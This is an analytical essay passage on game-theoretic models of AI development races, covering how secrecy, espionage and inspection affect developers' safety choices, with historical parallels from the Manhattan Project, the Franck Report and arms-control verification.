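*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

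A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that at 1 - e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. They choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the team now runs an extra risk of x, which lowers its expected payoff by x/2. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e), or µ/(ne) with n teams.

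If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level below s - Δ, so winning is worth at most s - Δ to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth s(1 - e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team stops trying to overtake when these values are equal, at s = Δ/e. A team that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

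For two teams, the formulas are as follows, with safety never rising above 1:

| What the teams know | Safety of the winner | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2e) | 1 - µ/(2e), or 0 if µ is at least 2e |
| Their own capability, x | x/(1 + e) | 1 - 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e, otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 1 - µ/(3e) if µ is below e, otherwise 1 - µ/(3e) + (µ - e)³/(3eµ²) |

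Putting numbers into them shows how much knowledge can matter:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the row with e = 1 and µ = 4, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2, because it fears it is behind. Such a team wins only if its rival is also below 2, so the winner cuts corners 25 percent of the time. If both capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever its rival is less than 1 behind, which happens 44 percent of the time. The rate is higher because two strong teams that would each have felt safe knowing only their own capability can now see when they are close.

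The last row shows that this can reverse. When enmity is lower and skill matters less, a team that can see its rival is well behind takes fewer risks, and this outweighs the danger of close races.

In the model, a race is always safest when developers are completely ignorant, but that case no longer applies. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption in 2013 by pointing out that AI researchers knew their resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. Developers can now test their models against their rivals', so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

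Leaks can also bring in new competitors, as A. Q. Khan's did. When e = 1 and µ = 2, a race with five teams instead of two has at least a 60 percent chance of disaster, whatever the teams know.

### What if luck can decide the race?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but use two states instead of n teams and add luck. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how steeply. With m at 5, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62 percent of the time. With m at 20, it wins 88 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the highest score always wins.

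In one model, public knowledge of the states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with high enmity, the two are equally dangerous when m, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6, and openness is safer below that. Two states that know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from cutting corners, but that gain shrinks quickly as luck matters more, so they quickly become more careful. A state that only suspects it is behind changes its behaviour much more slowly.

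Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well what a given effort would achieve, and they were spending heavily and keeping their results secret. If this pattern holds generally, openness is safest early in a race, when governments care least about secrecy, and may become dangerous near the end.

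The historical evidence for the rest of the model is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on the false belief that the United States was behind. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it learned the truth, so the false belief may explain why the build-up started but not why it continued.

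### The desperate follower

In both of these models, a close race is dangerous because the two sides push each other to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that a race can become safer when the follower catches up. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period they can use the technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that has caught up can risk waiting, because it has a fair chance of winning safely later. A state that is behind may be able to win only by rushing out a crude version.

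Suppose a follower is sure to lose if it waits, and that rushing out a crude version of the technology carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. If the crude version has a 40 percent chance of winning, the follower should rush once it considers defeat more than about 22 percent as bad as a disaster. If the chance is only 10 percent, that threshold rises to about 52 percent. The most worrying follower is therefore hostile and fairly capable. A weak or less hostile follower holds back, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

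The disagreement comes mostly from what the follower can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and with public knowledge the weaker team never wins, so the follower's desperation matters only because it puts pressure on the leader. Stafford and colleagues let the follower act first and cause the disaster. They also give a tied state a reason to wait, whereas the teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and then race. Which model fits better depends on whether a crude version of the technology would be useful at all. A badly made atomic bomb might fail, but a half-tested AI system could do a lot of damage.

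*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, as did players whose opponent had just chosen it. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after neither of their preregistered hypotheses held up, so the patterns need another test. Players could also see each other's moves, so the experiment does not compare openness with secrecy.

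### Would more spying mean more accidents?

One could argue from these models that espionage makes a disaster more likely, because theft narrows the leader's lead, spies tell each side how far the other has progressed, and discovering a spy makes governments more hostile.

The model with public knowledge gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.8 ahead, so it can choose complete safety. If spies cut its lead to 0.4, its safety falls to 0.5. If the theft also raises enmity to 1, its safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent.

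A theft that the leader never notices is also dangerous. The leader still believes it is 0.8 ahead, so it keeps its safety level at the maximum. The follower can then overtake it by setting its own safety level just below 0.6, which makes the chance of disaster slightly over 40 percent.

The point about hostility holds most reliably, because more hostility never makes a race safer in any of these models. Still, governments expect their rivals to spy, so the arrest of a minor agent probably adds little hostility. The other two points depend on the race. Knowing the rival's position makes both sides more careful if luck matters a lot, and theft may stop a desperate follower from gambling.

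A bigger problem is that the competitors in these models cannot attack each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention preventive war but don't model it, and they leave spying to future work. A wide lead protects against accidents because the leader has time to be careful, but it might also frighten a follower into a preventive strike. A policy that reduced accidents by stopping all theft could therefore make war more likely.

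In Armstrong and colleagues' model, theft does not always calm the follower. Before the theft in the example, the follower expects the leader to succeed, which is worth 1 - 0.8 = 0.2 to it. Afterwards the leader succeeds only half the time, so the follower's position is worth 0.1. The follower now has more reason to attack, because it will still lose the race and also faces an even chance of disaster. Theft reduces the motive for war only if a close second place is worth having, as in the earlier examples of preventive war, where a good copy left the follower with a 45 percent chance of winning a later war.

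### Slowing down together

Rivals that fear an accident might also agree to slow down, and secrecy makes this harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the company that stops first knows its rival will follow. If each finds out only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. With a long enough delay, both may keep racing until disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred to stop.

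Faster detection doesn't always help, however. If each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection can tempt it to keep going until it sees the other stop, so both end up waiting. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only once detection is faster still.

In a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can pause and restart. Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if a company can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think both models might apply to the United States and China. If so, a spy who reported on unreleased capabilities could make a mutual slowdown easier to sustain, even if the same spy's thefts made the race closer.

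### Knowing how far and knowing how

A state can hide its progress in a technology, the methods behind it, or both. The Manhattan Project hid both until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the achievement and the Smyth Report disclosed some of the methods. AI developers mostly advertise their test results but keep their training methods secret. They reveal much less about models they have not released.

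In the models of accidents, news of an achievement changes what the rivals know, while a leak of methods changes how far apart they are. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 didn't help the Americans build rockets, but they sped up their own programme in response and launched a satellite within four months. A stolen method, by contrast, may bring a follower closer without the leader knowing that it has a reason to hurry.

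Even safety methods can make a race more dangerous if they leak. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, both sides can hold back the most powerful version of a technology while its risk of disaster is above about 20 percent. If better safety methods cut that risk to below about 17 percent, both sides rush to use it, and the overall danger rises. The danger falls again only if the methods keep improving.

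A leader could also share some methods deliberately. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A follower that can steal those discoveries gets them without promising anything, so a leader that expects theft has less to offer.

Making achievements visible while protecting methods well is probably the best way to reduce both accidents and war, at least while luck still matters in the race. Rivals could then see whether they needed to hurry, but couldn't erase the lead that lets the leader take care. Espionage rarely produces this combination, because spies who can observe a rival's work can usually steal it too.

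### The race against a German bomb

The United States entered the race for the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in late 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that their former colleagues would build a bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in 1939. But in 1942 the Germans concluded that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and continued only a small reactor project. That same year the Americans set up the Manhattan Project, and they spent the next three years racing a German bomb effort that had effectively ended.

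By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb programme, but General Groves wanted firmer proof. He had helped set up Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe to look for German nuclear work. In November 1944 they found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of Alsos, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following April the team found the main German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction.

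The Manhattan Project continued after news came that the Germans had given up on building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing this, but hardly anyone else left. The United States had already spent most of the money, was still at war with Japan, and had begun to think about the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Fear of Hitler therefore explains why the Americans began the project, but not why they went ahead with a test that some of them still worried about.

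Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Good intelligence in 1942 might have changed more minds than the Alsos mission's findings did in 1944, because the American project was smaller and easier to abandon. But a spy would still have had to convince Washington that the Germans had given up for good and were not just hiding their work.

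The German case also shows a gap in the idea that ignorance is safest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know how many rivals they have even when they know nothing about each other's abilities, whereas the Americans did not know whether they had any rivals. A side that doesn't know this would be cautious to assume that somebody is close behind, and both sides can assume it at once.

### Bohr's proposal and the Franck Report

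Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed and to begin talks on controls, without sharing the design. He thought Soviet physicists would be able to build a bomb anyway, so secrecy would gain only a few years. Telling them early might win some trust, whereas a disclosure made after the bomb had been used would look like a threat.

Churchill received Bohr badly in May 1944. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

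In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, made a similar case. The Franck Report argued that the Soviets could repeat the American work within a few years however well the Americans kept their secrets, and that controlling the uranium supply would not stop them. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. Other scientists advising the government replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

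The committee was right about the timing, though partly because of spies it did not know about. Those spies also undermined much of what Bohr had hoped to gain. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project and knew that his allies had spent years hiding it from him. Telling him in 1944 would have given away very little, but it might not have won his trust, given how little he trusted anyone. He would surely have wanted his own bomb whatever Roosevelt said.

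The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, after the decisions it addressed had already been made. Rendall and colleagues expect a race for superintelligence to encourage secrecy too, and warn that this would make the risks harder to debate in public.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Bohr's kind of openness eventually requires inspection, because a government has no reason to believe a rival's account of its own programme. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often refuse inspection. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also show their own government how to attack or how to win an arms race.

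Suppose a state will give up cheating only if inspectors have at least an 80 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that any inspections giving them more than a 60 percent chance would reveal enough to make an attack on the state worthwhile. Then no level of access will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections did not create this risk of attack, the two sides could always agree on them, however tempting it was to cheat. Private information about a weapons programme therefore does not explain a war unless we also know why the suspected state did not allow inspections.

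They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. He obstructed the inspectors most at those sites, which senior American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Lake's preferred explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to keep fearing him, is compatible with this one but fits the pattern of obstruction less well.

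Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could check on it without inspections. Checking armies and aircraft factories would have required inspections, and Britain did not want France to see how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In this case espionage made an arms treaty possible, because spies could count ships without learning much else that mattered.

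The CIA described the same difficulty in a 1951 report on disarmament: more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide anything but would also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory they used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

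An AI laboratory is more like an aircraft factory than a dockyard, because an inspector who could check what a model can do might also learn how to build it. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust that inspector, and the CIA's use of the weapons inspection teams in Iraq for spying gave governments good reason not to. A device like the missile sensor would be better. For AI, it would have to measure how much computing power a developer was using, or what its models could do, without giving anyone access to the weights.
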